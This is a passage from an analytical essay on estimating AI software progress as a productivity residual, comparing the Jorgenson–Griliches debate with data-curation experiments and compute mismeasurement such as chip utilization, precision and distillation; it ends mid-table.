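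Of the remaining corrections, he thought the new construction prices were legitimate and would have used a similar series himself for those years. He objected to using consumer durables prices for equipment. Consumer durables were mostly mass-produced goods such as television sets, while firms often bought machinery built to order, so the price of one was a poor guide to the price of the other. Cars were the only important item in both categories, and the official statistics already used the same car prices for both. He agreed that the initial account had misallocated depreciation when weighting capital goods, but he rejected the further adjustment to the weights for changes in asset prices.

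The two studies used different procedures, but both found that education raised the quality of labour by 0.75% a year between 1950 and 1962. Adjusting for this shrinks the residual. Denison had also adjusted for changes in the age and sex of the workforce, which reduced average labour quality as measured by pay. Jorgenson and Griliches agreed with this adjustment but hadn't made it. Including it would have raised their productivity estimate, and so enlarged the residual, by 0.11 points.

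Denison thought that their conclusions about knowledge would not follow even if all the numbers were right. They had not measured the costs or returns of research, so a small residual could not show that the benefits of research matched its costs. If their corrections had left the gains from new knowledge in the residual, a tiny residual would mean that knowledge had contributed very little, which Denison found implausible. If the corrections had moved those gains into capital, no one could use the residual to judge how much knowledge had contributed.

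### How much of the residual survived

Jorgenson and Griliches included 0.58 points for capital utilization in their input growth for 1950–62. Removing this adjustment would raise their estimate of the residual from 0.30 to about 0.88. For 1945–65, removing the 0.60-point adjustment would raise it from 0.10 to about 0.70. These figures are rough because the corrections interact, and Denison would have reversed several of the others too. Both sides published further papers in 1972. Hulten reports that Denison again found a residual far from zero after removing the utilization adjustment and comparing the same years.

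In his 1988 retrospective, Griliches reviewed the criticisms of the 1967 paper, especially those of its utilization adjustment, and remained sympathetic to its main argument. He still thought that the available measures of capital missed improvements in quality and did not account for how intensively firms used their equipment.

By 1994 Griliches was more modest about how far such corrections could go. He described a consensus in the literature, including his own work with Jorgenson, that measurement errors may play a significant role in the residuals but "could not really explain them away". Better-quality labour and capital accounted for much of the growth in productivity. The rest came from gains in efficiency and technology that nobody had measured directly, partly reflecting research and its benefits to people who hadn't paid for it. Economists had also tried treating research spending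 as a form of capital and looking for economies of scale. Griliches judged these effects to be real but too small to account for most of the residual.

Hulten, writing in 2001, saw no clear consensus on how to divide growth between capital and technology, and noted that some later work supported Jorgenson and Griliches. Official American statistics, however, continued to show a substantial residual. In the figures he reproduces, private business output grew by 4.0% a year from 1948 to 1973, and productivity accounted for 2.1 percentage points of that.

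Hulten credits the 1967 paper with a contribution that outlasted its main estimate. It tied the measurement of each input to the theory of production and divided labour and capital into many types rather than treating each as uniform. It also encouraged economists to study what caused the residual. Hulten cites a study of the American electrical machinery industry by Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri, which found productivity growth of 1.99% a year from 1960 to 1980. They attributed 42% of it to economies of scale, 35% to technical innovation and 21% to the costs of adjusting inputs, leaving 2% unexplained. An analyst can therefore explain nearly all of a residual without showing that it was a measurement error. Economies of scale, for example, raise output per unit of input even when every input is counted correctly.

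### Better computers made from unchanged chips

Griliches used the American computer industry to show the danger of a partial correction. Until 1986, government statisticians assumed in the national accounts that computer prices stayed the same from year to year, even though each new model did far more for the money. They then introduced a hedonic price index, which separates changes in price from changes in quality by estimating statistically what buyers pay for characteristics such as speed and memory. Because the new index fell by 15% a year or more, measured computer output grew much faster, and this one index produced about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s.

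Griliches considered the index itself a major advance. But the statisticians did not make the same quality adjustment for semiconductors, which are among a computer maker's most important purchases. Suppose a manufacturer's quality-adjusted output grows by 20% a year, and half of its costs are for chips whose quality-adjusted quantity also grows by 20%. If the accounts record no growth in chips, they understate the manufacturer's input growth by 10 percentage points and overstate its productivity growth by the same amount. They also understate the chip maker's output and productivity growth. Some of the productivity growth attributed to the computer industry had therefore taken place at its suppliers.

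To estimate whether research was becoming less productive, Griliches compared productivity growth with research spending across 143 manufacturing industries. The main coefficient in his statistical model can be read as the extra return on research. For 1958–73, this return was about 33% with the computer industry and 32% without it. For 1978–89, it was 30% with computers but only 12% without them, so the return appeared to have collapsed only when computers were excluded.

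For a more even treatment, he then deflated the computer industry's purchases of materials with the same price index as its output, applied a similar index to the output of the electronic components industry, and raised productivity growth in pharmaceuticals to reflect cheaper generic drugs. The estimated return for 1978–89 became 46% with computers and 35% without, and the decline disappeared. Griliches still judged the theory that opportunities for invention were running out "not proven", largely because the data weren't good enough.

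The accounts of AI progress described earlier have a similar imbalance, since their benchmark scores reflect improvements in models, but they count tokens without adjusting for the quality of the text. If a laboratory's supplier finds a cheaper way to produce good text, the productivity gain is real, but it is the supplier's. It should be counted for the industry as a whole but not for the laboratory.

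### Correcting both sides, one item at a time

A correction to inputs often requires a matching correction to output. In Denison's calculation for 1950–62, the new prices for equipment and inventories raised input growth by 0.16 points and output growth by 0.09, so estimated productivity growth fell by 0.07 points, less than half of what the input correction alone would imply. In AI, the output is capability, as measured on some scale. Suppose an analyst lowers an estimate of software progress to account for better training text, but measures capability with a benchmark on which the best models already score near the maximum. The benchmark understates the newest models' improvement, so the original residual may already have been too low, and the correction for text lowers it further.

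Each of the five corrections also needs its own evidence, so they can't be accepted or rejected as a package. The adjustments for schooling and machine hours each reduced the residual by roughly half a percentage point, but the evidence for the schooling adjustment was stronger. It used data on pay and school attendance that covered much of the workforce, and a critic working independently got the same number. The adjustment for machine hours extended a trend from a small class of equipment to everything from houses to farmland.

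Griliches said his research programme emphasized explicit tests of each proposed adjustment more than Denison's did. For an uncounted input in AI, such a test requires a measure of the input's quantity and independent evidence of its effect on capability. If the measure covers only part of the input, as the data on factory motors did, the analyst has to justify extending it to the rest. A small final residual can't replace this evidence, because the same corrections left a residual of 0.10% a year when measured from 1945 and 0.72% when measured from 1953.

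## Data quality and curation

Most of the text for a model's initial training run comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and developers discard nearly all of it. The text they keep has changed a great deal since 2019. In the most direct experiment so far, newer text reduced the compute that small models needed by a factor of 12, while newer training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But most of the newer text comes from the same archive, so much of the 12-fold reduction may reflect better selection rather than additional input.

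### From web pages to training text

Developers turn an archive of web pages into training text in several steps, and a token count does not measure how much these steps improve the text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured the contribution of several of these steps by varying only the text while keeping the model, the training procedure and the number of tokens fixed. Their pool held every Common Crawl page from before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens. Their main score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

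The first step in curating web data is to run a program that separates the text of each page from its code, menus and advertisements. Many older datasets used the plain-text versions that Common Crawl supplies. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 20.7 when trained on these versions, and 24.1 and 24.5 when trained on text from two stricter extraction programs.

Developers then apply simple rules, such as discarding pages that aren't in English or that repeat themselves. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that, in a sample of the same pool, a filter for English kept 28% of the tokens and a filter against repetition kept 45%. RefinedWeb, a widely used set of such rules, kept 13%.

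Deduplication removes copies and near-copies so that training doesn't use compute on repeated text. The choice of method seems to matter little, since the two methods Li and colleagues compared gave scores within 0.2 points of each other.

Next, a classifier scores each remaining page by how much it resembles examples of good text. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a common version in which a large language model rates a sample of pages and a much smaller model learns to predict its ratings. Li and colleagues got their best results from a very simple classifier based on words and pairs of words, but the choice of examples made a big difference. The table gives scores for models with 6.9 billion parameters.

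| Examples of good text | Share of pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 |
| Instructions with answers, and popular Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| Instructions with answers, and popular Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| Instructions with answers, and popular Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 |

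All six models have the same number of parameters and each trained on 138 billion tokens, so they are identical by any measure based on training compute. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing training text, so an analyst can't reliably adjust the token count for quality by having people grade a sample of pages.

The last step is mixing, in which developers decide how much text to take from each source. How much a source helps depends on the data the developer already has. A common choice was to replace a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. This raised the score by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, an older and loosely filtered dataset, but lowered it by 1.6 points when the web text had been through the new classifier.

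### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that forecasters should split progress into compute, algorithms and data, and that much of what they call algorithmic progress belongs under data. In his experience, few changes to algorithms had mattered much. He named two main exceptions, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and an extra stage of training after the initial run, but thought both depended heavily on the data. Anson Ho makes a related point in the Epoch AI newsletter about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Progress of 10× a year would make the later model's recipe about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different.

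Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. He thinks a model trained on Llama 2's kind of text would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even if the supply of that text were unlimited. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of mathematics, code and question-answering text, much of it machine-written, that targeted the skills developers test. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over successive generations.

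The example can't show how much the text contributed. Millidge says Qwen3's training data was larger as well as better, and training on more tokens takes more compute, which the usual accounts already include. He presents no detailed data, says he may have missed crucial considerations, and calls the argument "theoretically just vibes".

Li and colleagues provide a closer comparison with Llama 2. They trained a standard model of the same size on their filtered text, using about a seventh of Llama 2's training compute, and later did a longer training run to compare with Llama 3.

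| Model | Training tokens | MMLU, an exam-style test | 22 main tasks | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 49.2 | 34.1 |
| Li and colleagues, shorter run | 0.28 trillion | 50.8 | 48.9 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 66.2 | 57.6 | 46.3 |
| Li and colleagues, longer run | 2.6 trillion | 63.7 | 57.1 | 45.4 |

The saving against Llama 2 is more than sevenfold on MMLU, about sevenfold on the 22 main tasks, and less than sevenfold on all 53. Some of it may come from other differences in Meta's training procedure rather than from the text. The result supports Millidge's view that text matters a great deal, though a factor of seven is much smaller than the savings he imagines for Qwen3.

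Ho calls Millidge's case the best argument he knows for this position, but he isn't convinced that the numbers support it. Some studies try to exclude models that learned from machine-written text or from a larger model's outputs, and still find very fast progress. But he notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that help only at large scale. His own 2024 study attributed most of the efficiency gain to better use of data rather than of parameters. He considers this weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

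Millidge also proposed running training recipes from 2022 and 2025 on text from each of those years to see whether the improvement comes from the recipes or the text. He said he would bet heavily on the text.

### Every recipe on every corpus

Patel and Han published a larger version of this test in September 2026, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public training recipe and one public corpus of training text. A recipe includes the model's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts its parameters, the learning-rate schedule and similar settings. For 2019 they used GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For 2025 they used the recipe of OLMo-2, an openly published model, and UltraFineWeb, a much larger selection from the web.

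Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. For each combination, they searched for the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. All models used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and could process the same length of text at once. Patel and Han couldn't compare the models by loss on one fixed text because the corpora differed, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

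The compute multiplier is the compute budget at which an older recipe or corpus reached a given score, divided by the smallest budget at which the newer one reached the same score. A multiplier of 12 at 10¹⁹ operations means that the newer corpus needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach the score that the older one reached with 10¹⁹.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saved over six years | Per year | One-standard-deviation interval per year |
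|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45× to 1.57× |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19× to 1.29× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

The six-year figure for both together follows from the yearly rate, since 1.57 multiplied by itself six times is about 15.

Patel and Han summarize the result as 3.24 times more efficiency gain from data than from model improvements. That figure is the 12.0-fold compute saving from data divided by the 3.7-fold saving from model improvements. Because savings compound, this ratio overstates the difference, and a better comparison is how many times each change halves the compute requirement. Data halves it about 3.6 times and model improvements about 1.9 times, so data contributes about 1.9 times as much.

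### Why 12 times 3.7 came to 15

If the two savings were independent, adopting both the new corpus and the new recipe would save a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured joint saving was about 15. Noise probably can't account for the gap, because even the low ends of the two separate intervals multiply to about 26 over six years, while the high end of the joint interval gives about 20.

The shortfall makes it hard to say what share of progress came from data. If both separate savings start from the 2019 combination, a laboratory that switches to the new text first saves 12×, and the new recipe then saves a further 1.25×. A laboratory that switches recipes first saves 3.7×, and the new text then saves a further 4× or so. Measured in halvings, data accounts for 92% of the joint saving in the first order and 52% in the second. The average is 72%, but the experiment gives no reason to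 prefer it to either figure. Recipes account for a saving of 1.24× per year if they are counted first and 1.04× if they are counted last.

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They base this on the test scores of all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at a budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A model that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explains 88% of the variation in those scores.

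The compute savings from two improvements may not multiply even when their score gains add. Suppose that at a fixed compute budget, a new recipe raises the score by 4 points, new text raises it by 6, and both together raise it by 10. Converting points into compute requires knowing how many points a model loses each time its budget is halved. If every combination loses 2 points, the recipe saves two halvings (4×), the text saves three (8×), and both together save five (32×), which is 4 × 8. But if the model with both improvements loses 2.5 points per halving, its 10-point lead at the original budget is worth only four halvings (16×), half the expected saving.

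The 88% figure also describes the fit across all 49 scores in the grid, while the joint saving depends on the one corner that combines the newest recipe with the newest text. A model can fit the grid well on average and still fit that corner poorly. Each score also came from a single training run, so some of the unexplained 12% is noise.

Changes to recipes alone also save less in combination than their separate savings would predict. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the savings from a set of improvements tested one at a time multiply to 21.7×, but together the improvements saved 7.9×. In both experiments, the combined saving was a little over a third of the product. An analyst who multiplies separately measured gains to explain a residual will therefore tend to attribute too much of it to them.

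### From small models to large ones

The joint rate of 1.57× a year is well below the roughly 3× that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Patel and Han make this comparison themselves and suggest several reasons for the difference. The shared tokenizer rules out gains from better tokenizers, and some changes to recipes only help in larger models or with longer texts. They also think model research mainly served to make large training runs possible, rather than to save compute. Finally, they used only one recipe and one corpus per year, and other choices could have given quite different multipliers.

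The experiment's largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, is about one fifty-millionth of the 5 × 10²⁶ that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest initial training runs. Under the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has enough text for that in a single pass, so a larger corpus would have given little advantage from size alone. At 10²⁴ operations, the same rule gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 200 passes through OpenWebText, and the 2019 corpus would be at a much greater disadvantage. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the value of having more text.

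Careful selection, by contrast, may matter less for large models. Patel and Han suspect this because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing what it learned from good text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested selection on more than 500 models, with training budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. Keeping only the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ operations, and the fitted trend extrapolates to keeping 30% at 10²³. Selection still helped throughout the tested range, and the best method reduced the compute needed by a factor of 4.7 compared with using the whole pool of lightly cleaned text.

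Mohri and colleagues studied what happens when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They applied five filters to a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, then trained models of various sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version, reusing the text many times where necessary. Even the looser filters gave better results than the raw sample for models with 15 million parameters, but the raw sample eventually gave better results than all five filters for models with 330 million or more. When the team added pages with their words in random order, a model with 330 million parameters reached a lower loss than on the original sample, except when it got eight times as much scrambled text as normal text.

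Filters remove some useful text. A developer who can train on only a fraction of the available text loses little, but one who has already used everything else could have benefited from training on the discarded pages. Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the budget of the largest current runs. They didn't make this projection for the stricter classifier filter. They expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck, as it still is at present budgets.

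Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text for *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026). They made fourteen versions with different filters and nine by rewriting pages with a language model. For each version, they fitted the usual formula that predicts loss from the numbers of parameters and tokens. Changing the text altered every constant in the formula, including the exponents. The simplest correction for text quality, multiplying the token count by a quality factor, therefore fails because it leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Better text also doesn't reduce the compute needed by a fixed factor, because curves with different exponents move apart or cross as compute grows.

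Ardalani and colleagues found such crossings and warn developers against choosing text on the basis of small experiments. More reassuringly, Li and colleagues found that ten methods ranked in nearly the same order at 400 million parameters as at 7 billion, with a correlation of 0.885 between the scores. These findings are compatible because Li and colleagues covered a limited range of budgets and had plenty of text at each size, while Ardalani and colleagues extrapolated many of their crossings from fitted curves, beyond the budgets they tested.

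Their largest savings come from deduplication. Removing exact copies left 83% of the text, but they estimate that it improved compute efficiency 100-fold. They estimate that removing near-copies saves 300-fold over no deduplication and tenfold over removing only exact copies. These figures are inconsistent, because savings of 100-fold and tenfold would multiply to 1,000-fold, not 300-fold. Training the largest model in the study on the largest dataset would take about 10²² operations, but the fitted curves extend to 10³⁵. A 100-fold saving from one cleaning step is also hard to reconcile with savings of 5 to 12 times from much broader improvements in text. The experiments are good evidence that deduplication saves more compute than the amount of text it removes would suggest, but not that it saves a factor of 100 at any budget a laboratory has used.

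The estimated gain from better data depends on how performance is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites literature supporting a gain of at most 3× from data selection, but excludes it from its total as too uncertain. The paper's experiments measure loss on a text, whereas Patel and Han measure answers to questions, and better text probably helps more with answering questions. Neither figure can simply be subtracted from a residual estimated with the other measure.

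### Text that resembles the test

Filtering text requires some idea of what the text is for, and in practice developers keep the filters that raise benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a method that explicitly selects data to match benchmarks. The researchers ranked web pages by how closely they resembled practice questions from ten benchmarks and kept the closest tenth. Compared with the filter of Li and colleagues, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 on one pool of text and 2.5 on another.

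Models trained on text selected to resemble the ten benchmarks scored 66.5 on those benchmarks, against 64.8 with the older filter, but 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks, against 46.3. Text selected to resemble the 39 gave results at least as good as the older filter on both sets. Selection therefore has some general benefit if the targets are varied enough.

Targeting a single benchmark had stronger effects. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text selected to resemble MMLU answered 53% of MMLU's questions correctly. A model trained with the same compute on text selected for WinoGrande, a test of working out what ambiguous words refer to, got 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. An analyst who measured progress with MMLU alone would see a large gain in efficiency, although the developer had only changed what the model was good at.

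This does not require training on test questions. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU from their training text, the MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. Pages about school science help a model with school science questions even if none of them contains the answers.

The size of a saving therefore depends on the test. With the targeted text, the saving over the unselected pool ranged from 1.8× on WinoGrande to 10.4× on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Patel and Han's twelvefold figure is an average over ten tests of English knowledge and reasoning. The Pile, one of their corpora, did much worse than the older OpenWebText on OLMES, but it might have done better on tests of law or programming, because its 22 sources include medical papers, court opinions, patents and computer code. Ho thinks that tuning to benchmarks should make one only slightly more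 sceptical of fast measured progress, because models do carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Better selection or more input

Whether an estimate of software progress should exclude the gain from better text depends on what the developer gave up to get it. Common Crawl is free, and anyone can reuse it. A laboratory that selects better pages from the same archive hasn't bought more text. If inputs are defined as scarce resources with alternative uses, most of the improvement therefore counts as software progress. The name "algorithmic progress" is roughly accurate here, since a filter is an algorithm that operates on text instead of on the model.

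Selecting data takes resources, mostly during research. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments to develop their dataset, and a single run at 6.9 billion parameters took about 3,700 hours on an H100, a leading AI chip of the time. The finished filter takes little compute to run because it looks only at words and pairs of words.

Licensed archives and newly written material are different, because a developer has to pay for each addition. Patel and Han's experiment provides almost no evidence about such purchases. They note that most of their corpora are selections from Common Crawl, and that they didn't study expert-written material, machine-written text or other new sources. Their twelvefold saving is therefore mainly evidence about technique. Using it to estimate how much uncounted purchases added to the residual would exclude genuine progress.

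The mixing experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing additional sources. It found that adding Wikipedia, books, papers and code stopped helping once the web text was good enough. But those sources were free, and the tasks mostly tested language understanding. The team did add specialized text to prepare their final model for mathematics and programming. A laboratory that pays for medical or legal material probably wants similar specialized gains, which a general score would largely fail to capture.

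A laboratory can only improve its selection from a fixed archive so far, and Patel and Han warn that this uses up a finite stock. Buying text has no such limit, although each further batch may help less. To separate the two gains, an experimenter would have to add bought text while keeping the filter fixed, then improve the filter while keeping the text fixed. Public experiments have done the second many times, but they have not comparably measured the gain from text that a laboratory has to buy.

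## Mismeasured computation: hardware use, number formats and runs left out

Few leading laboratories publish how many operations they used for training, although compute, unlike text, has a physical unit that makes it look like the best-measured input in these accounts. Outsiders often work from what the computing cost or how many chips ran for how long. Neither measure accounts for how busy the chips were, so any change in chip utilization ends up in the residual. Most counts also include only the main training run of the released model. They leave out the larger models that helped train it and much of its reinforcement learning, which for one 2026 model took about twice as much chip time as the initial run.

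### Money, chip-hours and operations

The simplest way to measure computation is by spending. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing grew from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. Capacity grew faster, at about 3.1-fold a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. If capability, expressed in units of compute, grew 9.4-fold in a year, dividing by capacity growth would leave a residual of 3×, while dividing by spending growth would leave 3.9×. The additional factor of 1.3 comes from cheaper computing, not from better training methods.

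An estimator can avoid this error by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and by the manufacturer's advertised peak speed. This gives faster chips their proper weight, but it assumes that every chip works at full speed throughout.

The third method counts the operations themselves. A model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and learning from the token brings the total to about six, which gives the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule counts only the parameters used.

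The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same stretch of text. For an 8-billion-parameter model reading 8,192 tokens at a time, the fuller formula in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) adds 29% for attention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an openly released model from the company Reflection, puts attention at only about 2% of the total, because Beam compared tokens only within the same document. If developers train on longer texts, the rule will leave out more compute.

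Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods behind a database that many published residuals rely on. Epoch AI prefers to count operations, but when it has to work from chip time, it typically assumes that chips run at 30% to 50% of peak speed. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, it multiplied 2,500 chip-days by a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and an assumed 30%, which gave 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction even in its most reliable category of estimates, and a factor of 31 in its least reliable, which includes its figure for GPT-4.

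For some models, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. These figures are useless for measuring software progress because they assume that the model's methods were about as efficient as those of the comparison models, and differences in efficiency are what the residual is supposed to measure. Epoch AI marks these entries and tells users to leave them out of any study of compute and benchmark performance.

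### How much of its chips' capacity a run uses

Model FLOP utilization is the useful arithmetic a run performs, divided by what its chips could perform at rated peak:

utilization = (tokens per second × operations required per token) / (number of chips × peak operations per second)

Only operations that the model requires count as useful. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which keeps the chips busy without training the model any further. In one run described in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), counting this repeated work raised reported utilization from 26% to 33%. Anyone comparing utilization across laboratories has to check whether each one counts repeated work.

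A chip's advertised peak speed isn't a reliable ceiling. *LLMQ* (2025) timed a large matrix multiplication, the kind of arithmetic that chips do best, on several chip models. One reached only three quarters of its advertised speed, and another 108%.

A run also loses time to failures. When a chip or network link breaks, the laboratory usually has to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat whatever came after it. Engineers use "goodput" to mean the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that they keep. Beam's initial run lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, restarted 103 times and had a goodput of 77%. Part of the loss came from 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for something else. After each restart, the chips took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal speed, but this slowdown lowers average utilization rather than goodput.

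Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 chips, each with a rated peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 90 days and loses no time to failures. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 20% utilization they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵, and at 40% about 3.1 × 10²⁵.

If the laboratory raises utilization from 20% to 40% between two models and changes nothing else, the second model will be better because it has had twice as much training. The number of chips, the running time and the bill stay the same, so someone who counts any of these will wrongly conclude that the laboratory's methods became twice as efficient. Counting operations shows that compute doubled and efficiency stayed the same. Jorgenson and Griliches tried to remove the same kind of error in 1967 by adjusting capital for machine hours.

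Chip-based estimates of compute can be far off, and Beam is an example. At their rated peak, its chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 21.9 days. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, the rule of six gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 13% of that peak. This agrees fairly well with Reflection's own figures of 18% average utilization and 77% goodput, which multiply to 14%. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed 30% to 50% utilization, would have overestimated Beam's compute by a factor of 2.3 to 3.9 and so thought its training methods less efficient than they were.

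### Reported utilization since GPT-3

Google's paper on PaLM, its largest language model of 2022, popularized model FLOPs utilization, the share of the chips' peak computing speed that goes to the calculations the model requires. It reported 46% for PaLM and calculated 21% for GPT-3. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model. DeepSeek instead published chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, which imply about 35% of peak 16-bit speed. The runs behind *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, reached 56%.

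| Training run | Year | Share of rated peak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 21% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3, largest model | 2024 | 38% to 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 35% |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 2025 | 56% |
| Image and video model on 256 chips | 2026 | 26% |
| Beam, initial run | 2026 | 21% in steady running, 18% on average |
| Beam, later training on long texts | 2026 | 13.7% and 7.7% |

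Utilization more than doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM but has not risen steadily since. The newest models can have low utilization without worse engineering, because chips have become faster, clusters have grown, and a mixture of experts has to move a lot of data between chips for the arithmetic it does. Epoch AI found utilization figures for 22 notable models and estimated an upward trend of 1.1× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0× to 1.2×. This trend accounted for about 7% of the growth in training compute. If someone counted chip-hours, ignored utilization and found a residual of 3× a year, correcting for the trend would reduce it to about 2.7×.

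### Which published residuals utilization affects

Changes in utilization cannot inflate the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, because it uses parameter and token counts and no chip data. They also cannot inflate the results of experiments that fix the number of operations, such as Patel and Han's comparison of training recipes and text.

Some estimates, including the 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues and Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025, take compute figures from Epoch AI's database. Errors in assumed utilization affect these figures only for models whose compute Epoch AI calculated from chip time. Epoch AI bases its assumption for those models on comparable models from about the same time, so an industry-wide improvement in utilization should mostly cancel out. Errors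 remain for laboratories with unusually high or low utilization.

Estimates based on money or time are the most exposed to changes in how efficiently hardware is used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studies how fast the price of running a model at a given benchmark score has fallen. As quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it attributes about 3× a year to algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. If companies that sell access to models learn to keep their chips busier, their costs fall and the figure attributed to algorithms rises. The same problem affects the half of Tadepalli's pooled estimate that comes from falling prices, and contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where an entrant can win by writing faster code for the same arithmetic.

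Combining different measures can omit gains from better hardware utilization. Korinek and McKelvey estimate the growth of training output by multiplying the growth in chip capacity by the 3× a year from the 2024 study. Neither factor rises when chips become busier, because the first measures capacity and the second is a residual based on parameters and tokens. If utilization improves, their estimate of output growth will be too low.

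### Lower-precision arithmetic

Chips can perform more operations per second when they store each number in fewer bits. Developers typically used 32 bits before 2019, later moved to 16, and now use 8 or even 4 for some of the work. For the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.51 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers.

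Epoch AI counts all operations equally, whatever their number format, which can make the residual too small. Suppose a laboratory switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and performs 1.6 times as many operations on the same chips in the same time. Rounding errors make each operation slightly less useful, so the training is worth only 1.44 times as much. Measured in operations, compute grew 1.6-fold and efficiency appears to have fallen by 10%. Measured in chip-hours, compute didn't change and efficiency rose by 44%. The gain depended both on chip designers adding circuits for 8-bit numbers and on methods that keep training stable at low precision, but counting operations attributes all of it to compute, and counting chip-hours attributes all of it to software.

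Number formats also cause outright errors in compute estimates based on chip time. DeepSeek-V3 did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits. Using Denain and Wu's figures for peak chip speed, it ran at 35% of the 16-bit peak but 23% of the 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 35% would overstate its compute by about half. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak, so utilization can exceed 100%. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI knew the chip and the training time but not the number format, which left its compute estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

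### Models that train other models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". According to Anson Ho in the Epoch AI newsletter, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and between one-thirtieth and one-fortieth of the training compute. But DistilBERT's figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, the teacher it could not have existed without.

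Counting the teacher's training compute reduces the saving, but by less when more students share the teacher. If training BERT took 1 unit of compute, training DistilBERT took 0.03. With ten students, each one's share of the teacher's compute is 0.1, so the total per student is 0.13 and the saving is 1 / 0.13, or about 8×.

| Students sharing the teacher's cost | Compute per student (teacher = 1) | Apparent saving |
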